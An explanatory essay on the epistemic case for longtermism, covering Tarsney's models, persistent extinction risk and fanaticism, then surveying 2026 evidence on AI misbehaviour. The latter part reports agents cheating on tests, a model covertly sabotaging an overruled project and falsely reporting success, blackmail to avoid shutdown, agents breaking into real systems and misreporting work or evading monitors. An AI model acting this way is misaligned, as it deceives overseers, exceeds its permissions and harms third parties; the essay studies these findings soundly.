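People forecast the distant future worse than the near future, and nobody has a data set of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* asks whether, as we look further ahead, the value at stake grows faster than our ability to influence it shrinks. The paper compares two ways of spending $1 million. The near-term option is a health programme that saves about 333 lives, counted as 10,000 years of healthy life, or one unit of value. The long-term option slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

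Two kinds of event could cancel the long-term benefit. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the donation helped save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, so the region would have had a civilisation anyway. After the first such event, the donation makes no further difference. If these events come at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt).

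In the simpler model, humanity stays on Earth and produces the same amount of value every year. The expected value of the long-term option is

p × vₑ × ∫ e^(−rt) dt,

with the integral running from the year 3022 until Earth becomes uninhabitable, some 500 million years later. Here p is the amount by which the money raises humanity's chance of surviving the first thousand years, and vₑ is the value produced on Earth each year.

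Tarsney sets p by supposing that if everyone alive worked only on survival for a thousand years, they could raise its chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a figure he thinks is almost certainly far too pessimistic. He sets vₑ at 600,000 units, roughly the value of six billion people each living a healthy year.

Unless r is extremely small, the integral is close to 1/r, the average wait for a cancelling event. The long-term option is then worth about 0.000000012 ÷ r, so it beats the health programme only if r is below about 0.000000012 a year. At that rate, cancelling events would be more than 80 million years apart on average.

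In the other model, people begin to settle the stars in the year 3022 and spread outward at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney replaces vₑ with

vₑ + vₛ × n((t − tₗ)s).

The new term counts the value produced away from Earth. The speed of expansion is s, its starting date is tₗ, and n(x) is the number of stars within x light years. Each star supports 300 million people, which makes vₛ 30,000 units a year. Tarsney calls this the cubic growth model because a sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius. People who expand for ten times as long therefore reach about a thousand times as many stars, at least until there are no more stars in the galaxy to reach. The model gives the value of this expansion if it happens, but whether people could do it is a separate question.

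| Cancelling events per year (r) | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |

The health programme is worth 1 on this scale. With settlement, the long-term option wins if cancelling events happen less than about once every 7,400 years (r below about 0.000135). Tarsney considers that plausible but not obvious. He calls the Earth-bound threshold extremely demanding, because the evolution of another intelligent species could push r above it even without a catastrophe.

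But the Earth-bound threshold depends on pessimistic inputs. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk and the Solar System one day supports a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, the threshold rises to 0.006, or one event every 170 years. That is 500,000 times higher, and so easier to meet, though Tarsney has changed only two numbers, neither of which anyone can measure. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce risk by 1 in 100,000. That is 1 in 100 million for $1 million, which would give the same threshold without any growth in value.

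Tarsney concludes that the case is significantly harder, though not impossible, to make without interstellar settlement. He also suspects longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. With one cancelling event every 100,000 years, for example, 99% of the benefit arrives within the first million years.

### Why continuing danger shrinks the benefit

Longtermists often argue that extinction would be enormously bad and that the risk of it is high. David Thorstad, a philosopher who co-edited the 2025 collection on longtermism, argues that the second claim weakens the first. If humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, it probably won't last long, so saving it once adds far fewer future lives than the table suggests.

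A short calculation shows how much less. Let d be the risk of extinction in each century. If humanity gets through the present century, it can expect (1 − d)/d more. With d at one in six, Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, that is five centuries. A project that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × d, so the project is worth

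f × d × (1 − d)/d = f × (1 − d) centuries.

Even a project that removed all of this century's danger would gain less than one extra century, because the same danger returns in the next. A higher d makes the project worth slightly less.

At ten billion lives a century, those five centuries hold 50 billion people instead of a hundred trillion. To match bednets, $1 billion would then have to lower the risk by 5 in a million, 2,000 times more than before. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 1 in 100,000 for AI safety would still beat bednets, but by a factor of two instead of 4,000. Someone who shares Ord's fears could reply that he puts the risk from AI alone at one in ten, so preventing 1% of that risk would lower the total by 1 in 1,000 and beat bednets by a factor of 200. That is still a strong case for AI safety, but a trillion lives for every $100 is out of reach, and the result now depends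 almost entirely on the guess that the money would prevent 1% of the risk.

To restore the larger numbers, longtermists usually suppose that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end. Thorstad argues that the danger must fall both steeply and soon. For humanity to last another 10,000 centuries on average, the risk in each century would have to drop from one in six to about one in 10,000. Humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten more dangerous centuries to reach that safer period, but only about a one in 9,000 chance of surviving fifty. If the safe period began after fifty dangerous centuries, it would add only 11 billion people in expectation, fewer than the dangerous centuries would.

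Tarsney notes that the dangers people fear most today were mostly unimaginable a century ago, so new technology may bring new risks as fast as people deal with the old ones. A longtermist can answer that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, if people align it and then use it to guard against other threats. That is possible, but it's a prediction about technology nobody has built.

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson is persuaded by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell's reply to Thorstad. Uncertainty helps longtermists here, because someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the danger will soon fall to a very low level should still expect a trillion future lives from that possibility, 20 times as many as from five dangerous centuries. Thorstad's argument is therefore very effective against anyone who is sure that high risk will continue, but less so against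 anyone who only thinks it likely. But the longtermist is once again basing the decision on the less likely scenario because more people live in it.

### Information that goes stale

In a chapter of the volume that Greaves and colleagues edited, Amanda Askell and Sven Neth argue that what people know now becomes less relevant the further ahead they look, so even someone who cares equally about all generations may have to base decisions mostly on nearer effects.

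Suppose a country is either free or unfree, and has a 10% chance of switching each century. A reform that makes it free today raises the chance that it will be free in ten centuries by about 11 percentage points. After a hundred centuries, the difference is only about 2 in 10 billion, so knowing about the reform would tell someone living then almost nothing about whether their country is free.

Extinction, the clearest of Greaves and MacAskill's persistent states, doesn't switch back in this way. An alignment researcher who wants to prevent it has to predict whether her methods will work on the AI systems of the next few decades, and then assume that survival lasts, but she doesn't have to predict politics in the year 12,000. Askell and Neth's argument is therefore a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to shape the values or institutions of the far future. Tarsney similarly concludes that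 reducing existential risk may have higher expected value than reforming institutions, because later generations can more easily undo a reform.

David Bernard, an economist, has tried to measure how quickly predictions lose their value, using forecasts of the long-run results of randomised trials. *Far-future effects are the most important determinant of what we ought to do*, a forum post, reports his central estimate that if a forecast predicts that an action will produce a benefit 561 years from now, we should expect about 10% of that benefit. Beyond 561 years, each tenfold increase in the time horizon cuts the share roughly tenfold again.

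If that rate held, a steady benefit lasting from year 561 to year one million would count for about as much as 420 years of the same benefit at full weight. A million-year future would still matter more than the next century, but only a few times more. The extrapolation is weak because researchers can follow a trial for years or decades but not for five centuries. Trial participants are also not much like a species at risk of extinction, which either survives or doesn't. The post's author suspects that the true decay is even faster.

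### Could anything show the numbers to be wrong?

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who discuss longtermism on their podcast Increments, object that nobody could refute these numbers. Masrani's *Against longtermism* (2020) opens by quoting an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, which holds that we should lean towards strong longtermism "unless and until some objection proves damning". If no observation can count against the estimates, we could wait forever for such an objection.

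Suppose a critic complains that $1 billion can't lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The longtermist can reduce the estimate to 1 in 100 billion, and with 10²⁴ future lives, the money still saves the equivalent of ten trillion people. If the critic cuts the probability again, the longtermist can always move to a larger scenario, such as one with 10⁴⁵ lives, and no experiment would force either of them to stop.

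This is a fair description of what someone can do with the largest estimates, and a good reason to ignore them. It is less fair to the calculation with 10¹⁴ lives, where Greaves and MacAskill commit to a number in advance and two of their three examples fail. If astronomers discovered a large asteroid on course for Earth, the asteroid row would change by many orders of magnitude. But no one can correct the estimated effect of AI safety work, and the 4,000-fold margin depends on it.

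Wenzlhuemer compares longtermist arithmetic with the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961 to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy we might be able to detect. Drake multiplied the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the fraction of stars that have planets and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. Astronomers have since learned a lot about stars and planets, but nobody knows how often life begins, so the answer can be almost anything.

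Errors multiply in such a formula. If each of five factors could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 in either direction. Tarsney cites an analysis of published estimates for the Drake equation in which plausible values for the rate at which civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude. His models depend on that rate, because another civilisation could take humanity's place, so he gives results for a range of values of r instead of choosing one.

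The Drake equation is a poor way to count civilisations but a good way to find out what one doesn't know, so comparing Greaves and MacAskill's calculation to it does not show that their numbers are worthless. Used in the same way, their calculation shows that the result depends almost entirely on two things: whether safety work lowers the risk at all, and whether the danger stays low afterwards. Research could provide some evidence about the first, even if it never yields a precise figure.

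### Does everyone have a number anyway?

Defenders of longtermism reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. If a funder accepts that 10¹⁴ people may live, cares about them as much as about anyone else, and gives all of her $1 billion to bednets, she is acting as if AI safety work would lower the risk of extinction by less than 2.5 in a billion. She also says nobody understands the field, so she should find it hard to be so confident that the number isn't larger.

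Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about other ways to spend the money. A society that doubts every current project could pay for research into better ones or put the money in a fund for later. To show that no option is worthwhile, a sceptic would have to be nearly certain that every current project is useless and that nobody will ever find a useful one.

This reply works against anyone who treats "we can't know" as "the effect is zero". But the funder's choice reveals a probability only if she gives every possibility one exact probability and then maximises expected value. She might instead think the evidence supports only a range. If that range runs from raising the chance of extinction by one in a million to lowering it by one in a million, the average effect over 10¹⁴ lives could be anywhere from 100 million lives lost to 100 million saved. She has no evidence for choosing one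 figure in that range over another. Tarsney assumes exact probabilities throughout and leaves the alternative to other philosophers.

The range might also omit what turns out to matter most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have missed the enormous benefits of science and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can only act rationally on what they know at the time. But even if the medieval longtermists were rational, they could still have killed people, which is a reason to prefer projects that do little harm if the theory behind them turns out to be wrong.

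*When decay meets stakes*, an entry in an essay competition on longtermism, proposes a more practical answer in which forecasters would publish scored predictions about near-term stages of a longtermist plan and link them into a causal chain. Funders would make only reversible commitments until the plan had passed those tests. For example, an alignment plan might depend on researchers being able to detect deception in one generation of models and then in the next, and a failure at either stage would count against the plan.

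A procedure like this would answer part of Masrani's objection, because a plan could fail publicly within its backers' lifetimes. It would not produce a probability of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-range questions gave the organisers almost no basis for judging whose long-range estimates to trust. But a funder can stop paying for a method that has failed its tests without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

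### Tiny probabilities

Much of the remaining dispute is about fanaticism, which means letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do. Tarsney encounters this problem when he replaces single values with a range of possible ones. He suggests that everyone should give interstellar settlement at least a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, give at least the same chance to cancelling events coming no more than once in a million years. Those two assumptions alone make the long-term option worth about 47 times the health programme, even with his pessimistic value for p.

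Tarsney then adds a one-in-a-million chance, again assuming space settlement, that people surround stars with machines that capture their energy to run vast numbers of happy simulated minds. This makes the long-term option worth more than 100 billion times as much as the health programme. One reviewer of the paper put the probability of that scenario at perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls that estimate overconfident but grants that no evidence settles the matter.

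He warns that most of the expected value of a typical longtermist project could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On more optimistic assumptions, the probability might be 10⁻⁸ or more. Anyone who maximises expected value must act on the calculation in either case, though many people think this reasoning goes wrong at probabilities well above 10⁻¹⁸.

It is hard to say when a chance of saving many people becomes too small to act on. Suppose a donor can save 100 people for certain. A 99% chance of saving 1,000 seems better, and a 98% chance of saving 10,000 seems better still. Each further step saves ten times as many people but cuts the chance of success by a hundredth. After 2,000 steps, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 540 million. A donor who accepts every step, and whose preferences are consistent, has to choose that gamble over saving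 the 100 people. To avoid this, she must refuse one of the steps, but no particular step looks like the right place to stop.

Expected value also has a problem with infinite consequences. The Latecomer's *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future* considers someone who sees a 1-in-100,000 chance that actions have infinitely good and infinitely bad consequences. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so the expected value of giving $100,000 for malaria drugs is undefined. The expected value of burning the money to set fire to a neighbour's house is also undefined, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the drugs.

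Longtermists can avoid this problem by ignoring infinite outcomes or by counting only what happens before some date. Tarsney's settlement model stops at the death of the last stars, and the exact date hardly matters because some event has usually cancelled the benefit long before then. But a longtermist who ignores infinite outcomes because they are too improbable or too strange has to explain why a galaxy full of simulated minds should still count.

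Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety is much less exposed to this problem when it assumes 10¹⁴ future lives. They put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or more, which is far higher than many risks that people insure against. The chance that spending $1 billion would prevent one is much smaller, about 1 in 100,000. But a single voter's chance of deciding a US presidential election is far smaller than that, and few people consider voting fanatical.

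A rule that funders should ignore small chances would also have to specify how much spending to consider at once. With a cut-off of one in a million, a government could approve the whole $1 billion. A foundation that applied the same cut-off to each $1 million grant would reject all thousand of them, because each would have only a 1-in-100-million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

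## Is AI alignment an empirical field?

Greaves and MacAskill could only guess how many AI catastrophes safety work would prevent. Any such guess would be hard to defend if alignment researchers could study only imaginary machines. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) thinks that much of the subject still concerns such machines. He describes speculation about advanced AI, with existential risk studies as his main example, as "steeped in vagueness and brimming with unfounded assertions". This description fits the early work better than the recent work, because researchers can now test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. These agents break rules often enough for researchers to count the cases.

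### Arguments about machines nobody had built

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. A system for curing cancer and one for running a railway would both work better with more computing power and money, and neither could continue its work if someone switched it off. If the idea is right, people could lose control of a very capable system even though nobody built it to dominate anyone.

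Grba objects that software with a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument requires only that power would help with whatever purpose the system already has.

Nobody could test the argument in 2012, so its supporters relied on thought experiments. In one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) quotes this story alongside some real but much less dramatic cases. One program earned rewards for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end.

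These programs exploited badly chosen rewards, but they couldn't read instructions and so couldn't disobey them. Researchers can give instructions to agents built on language models and measure how often the agents follow them.

### Experiments on language models

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected, while the original model never did.

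The comparison groups make the result convincing. Models did not become hostile when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone can't have caused the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

Betley and colleagues altered a model on purpose, whereas *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models without retraining them, on 23 hacking exercises. Each exercise hides a string of characters that the model must find by breaking into a practice system. A model cheats if, for example, it looks up a published solution online or reads the answer from the test's own files. Kouremetis ran every model on every exercise under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs.

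Without a warning, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0%. Under the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. The 8.5% figure matters more for alignment, because a model without instructions against it might treat a web search as allowed.

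The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, covers more ordinary work. Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios, keeps the details private so that developers can't train on them, and records the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report this.

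| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The tracker's reports on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are dated one day apart, yet Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers evidently differ a great deal in how well they prevent cheating, whatever causes it.

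Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether cheating spreads from one agent to another, using 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Vaid varied the record of teammates' submissions that the agents could see. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% cheated.

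In experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. Agents also kept cheating on new work. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The 33% is poor evidence of disobedience, because telling agents that work is acceptable if it passes the visible tests comes close to inviting them to cheat. But the differences between groups are good evidence that bad behaviour spreads between agents.

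In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for behavior more serious than cheating. They gave each model the role of main research agent on a fictional project whose team planned to remove an AI system's capacity for introspection. The agent learned from the project's files that it had already objected and that the project leader had overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data needed for the procedure with zeros. The training finished normally but changed nothing, and Gemini reported success. It disclosed the switch only when the leader asked pointed questions.

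Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, but told the team. Twenty runs are too few to show that a model never secretly sabotages projects, since one that does so 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of never doing it in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because the researchers adjusted the scenario until it provoked failures, particularly in Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of the Claude models.

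### Incidents on real systems

In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

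Anthropic found four cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that all four happened in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that in one case, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped the attack when it recognised that it was in a cloud account unconnected with the exercise.

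Anthropic missed one of the four cases at first. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a reliable rate, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts had signs of internet access that called for a closer look, and Anthropic used Claude to examine them.

A month later, Anthropic published a longer list of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It reports that Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they did minimal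 harm. Also in October, agents in another company's alignment test probed a research group's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents reached no private data.

Most of these incidents began in tests, many of which were designed to involve hacking, so evidence from everyday work is valuable. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people had used agents to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. Others claimed approval that reviewers hadn't given.

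Alignment tests have also affected what companies sell. In September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which concerned staying within authorised limits and reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI held the model back although no law obliged it to, which counts against Loi and colleagues' suspicion that concern about distant risks costs an AI company nothing.

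### Do models act against instructions?

People cite this evidence for three claims: that models sometimes act against instructions, that this behaviour will persist or get worse in more capable models, and that it could end with humanity permanently losing control. Each claim needs its own support. The best-known criticism of the field's methods addresses the evidence for the first claim.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a developer didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers at the time reported remarkable conversations with their animals. Herbert Terrace, who had led one such project with a chimpanzee called Nim, later reviewed the recordings and concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue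 that work on scheming has similar faults, because it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes models in words that presuppose human motives.

Lynch and colleagues are open to much of this criticism. They searched for alarming behaviour, led with the clearest transcript, and wrote of what Gemini "believes". Gemini 3.1 Pro noted in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It committed sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too little data to tell whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour. A model given a file full of office conflict may simply be continuing the story as a thriller.

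Anthropic's account of an earlier experiment supports that suspicion. In 2025 its researchers put models in scenarios where they could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, and some models did. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company now traces the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. If that explanation is right, Claude was doing something close to what Nim did, and the blackmail is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. It could still do harm, because a copied threat can frighten the person who receives it.

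The complaint about control conditions no longer holds for the field as a whole. Vaid preregistered his experiments and changed one thing at a time, and Kouremetis gave the same models the same exercises under different instructions. Neither needs to assume anything about motives. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of Summerfield's co-authors worked, found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the AISI paper, states that it uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive.

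Some of the incidents are weaker evidence of disobedience than the headlines suggest. In the hacking exercises, Claude was told to break into the targets and wrongly told that they were simulated. Much of the fault lay with whoever connected the exercise to the internet. The 8.5% of runs in which models cheated despite an explicit ban are stronger evidence that models act against instructions than the break-ins are.

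### Will more capable models behave worse?

Anyone can test part of this claim whenever a company releases a model. The results so far show no consistent trend. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempted to cheat, and infers that the details of training matter a lot. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, four successive versions of Claude Opus interfered without permission in 8, 13, 2 and 5 runs out of 20. OpenAI shelved one model because it did worse than its predecessor, and less than two months later its next Astra model had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test. Anthropic says its newer models no longer resort to blackmail.

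This counts against the simple view that AI systems become more disobedient as they become more intelligent. It also suggests that developers can reduce bad behaviour when they work at it, which is encouraging for alignment research.

The damage from cheating can grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same or falls. If the share of tasks on which agents cheat halves but companies give them ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises fivefold. AISI adds that a more capable model may find more damaging ways to cheat. During one hacking exercise that a mistake had made impossible to complete, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

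Models that learn one kind of misbehaviour in training may also develop others. InternetUA mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That fits Betley and colleagues' finding that training models to write insecure code led to broader misbehaviour.

The hardest problem is that a fall in detected cheating could mean that models are cheating less or hiding it better. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and often the reasoning they wrote while working didn't mention it either. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand and, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but it would also believe this if a model had hidden its cheating well enough. Evaluators can test their monitors by planting known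 cases of cheating, and AISI did use known cases to estimate how many its monitor misses, but such tests cover only the kinds of cheating people have already thought of.

### From cheating to losing control

Deleting a colleague's file is far less serious than taking over the world, and Thorstad examines an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that is meant to connect the two. Carlsmith argues that by 2070, people will be able to build powerful agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned agents will then seek power over people, and this will grow until humanity has lost all control, which will be an existential catastrophe.

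Thorstad's main objection is to the step in Carlsmith's argument where AI systems seek power, which he explains by comparison with money. Money helps with almost any goal a person has, and most people pursue some of it. But few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Carlsmith needs to show that many AI systems would pursue so much power that people could never recover control, not just that power would be useful to them or that they would pursue some. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this.

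Some researchers have tried to prove part of it mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Suppose, for example, that an agent can shut down for good, or enter a room with three places and stay in whichever it prefers. If the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to these four outcomes in every possible order, shutting down gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, so a patient agent enters the room in the other three-quarters.

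Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a place that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If nine states are in Dreamland and three are in the room, the same counting puts the best outcome in Dreamland in nine cases out of twelve, so most agents should go there and stay. If that is right, developers can easily make most agents harmless by adding a Dreamland. But if it seems absurd, because any sensible agent would regard nine ways of counting sheep as much the same, then counting outcomes is a bad way to predict what an agent will do.

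He also points out that rewards in training aren't assigned at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but it isn't luck that a decently brought-up person prefers to help. These objections seem to me decisive against treating the theorem as a forecast, though they don't show what real training produces.

Thorstad's argument is weaker when he turns to real systems. He doubts that advanced models would misread a goal as badly as Russell's cancer-curing machine does, because language models understand ordinary morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a right answer to a question is limited evidence of how a model will act. AISI found cases in which a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead. Gemini's sabotage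 poses a different problem for Thorstad's argument, because the model was acting on an apparently moral objection when it deceived its team.

The incidents fit the rest of his argument better. Axios concludes that the models in both companies' July incidents were trying to complete their assigned tests and had no independent goals. A defender of instrumental convergence can answer that the theory never required independent goals. The OpenAI agents broke into another company because it might help them pass a test, which is a small example of seeking access as a means to an end. This is evidence that agents will seek some power, but not that they would seek enough to disempower humanity.

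An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The attack is a reason not to trust test environments to contain agents. Whether it is also a warning about permanent loss of control depends on the steps that Thorstad disputes.

Longtermists can also reply that they need to prove less than Thorstad asks. He wants an argument that a wide range of agents would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power. Greaves and MacAskill assume only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in their calculation, and a single badly trained system might be enough to cause one. Even if longtermists can't show that such power-seeking is probable, the chance of catastrophe could still be 0.1%. But that estimate still needs a justification, and Thorstad is right that weaker arguments for the danger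 make bednets look better by comparison.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity did. Their reason is that organisations take decades to reorganise around a new technology and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people can control a system without perfecting its goals, since engineers already limit what software may do, monitor it, and build in ways to stop it. They argue that a system that took its instructions as crudely as Russell's does would fail at much smaller tasks, so nobody would give it important ones.

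Some of what happened in 2026 supports them. AISI's defences held, and OpenAI withheld a model that acted outside its authorised limits. After each incident, people could investigate and make repairs, as they do after a train crash.

Other events suggest that ordinary precautions are less reliable than Narayanan and Kapoor hope. Anthropic discovered in August that Claude had broken into a real system in January. The coding agents in Zhang's study merged changes into the main version of a program without permission, which access limits should prevent. These are failures to apply known methods, and better management could correct many such failures. The deeper disagreement is that Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to stay small enough to learn from, while Carlsmith describes one that would leave people unable to correct it.

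### What is still speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They use "speculative" in an unusual way, to mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. Calling a risk speculative in this sense is a reason to study it. They compare it to the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further observations ruled the impact out.

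Disobedience by AI models is no longer speculative in any sense. Researchers have observed it, can test for it, and find it in a noticeable share of runs. Nobody can observe how the next generation of models will behave until those models exist, but evaluators can then check claims about them within weeks. If models learn to hide what they do, claims about their behavior will become partly untestable as well.

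Nobody has observed a permanent loss of control, and nobody could test it directly and then use the result. Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree about whether it is also improbable, and counting cheating agents can't settle that. Researchers can still test some of the steps that lead to it. If agents began keeping money or computing power after their tasks had ended, for no purpose a user had given them, Thorstad's comparison with ordinary people and money would look much less reassuring. If agents with wide permissions worked for years without doing so, Carlsmith's argument would be much weaker.

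## Is space settlement a real longtermist priority, and what is the evidence for it?

Space settlement is speculative in the sense that nobody has observed it, whereas alignment researchers can run tests on the systems they worry about. The only people living off Earth are a few astronauts on space stations, and they depend on supplies from the ground. But settlement matters much less to what longtermists recommend than the objection implies.

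### Who recommends settling space

Longtermist writers mostly cite space as a reason to expect a very large future, and only rarely as a project to fund now. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each, for a total of 10²³ people at any one time. On these assumptions, each second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents more than ten trillion potential people from ever living.

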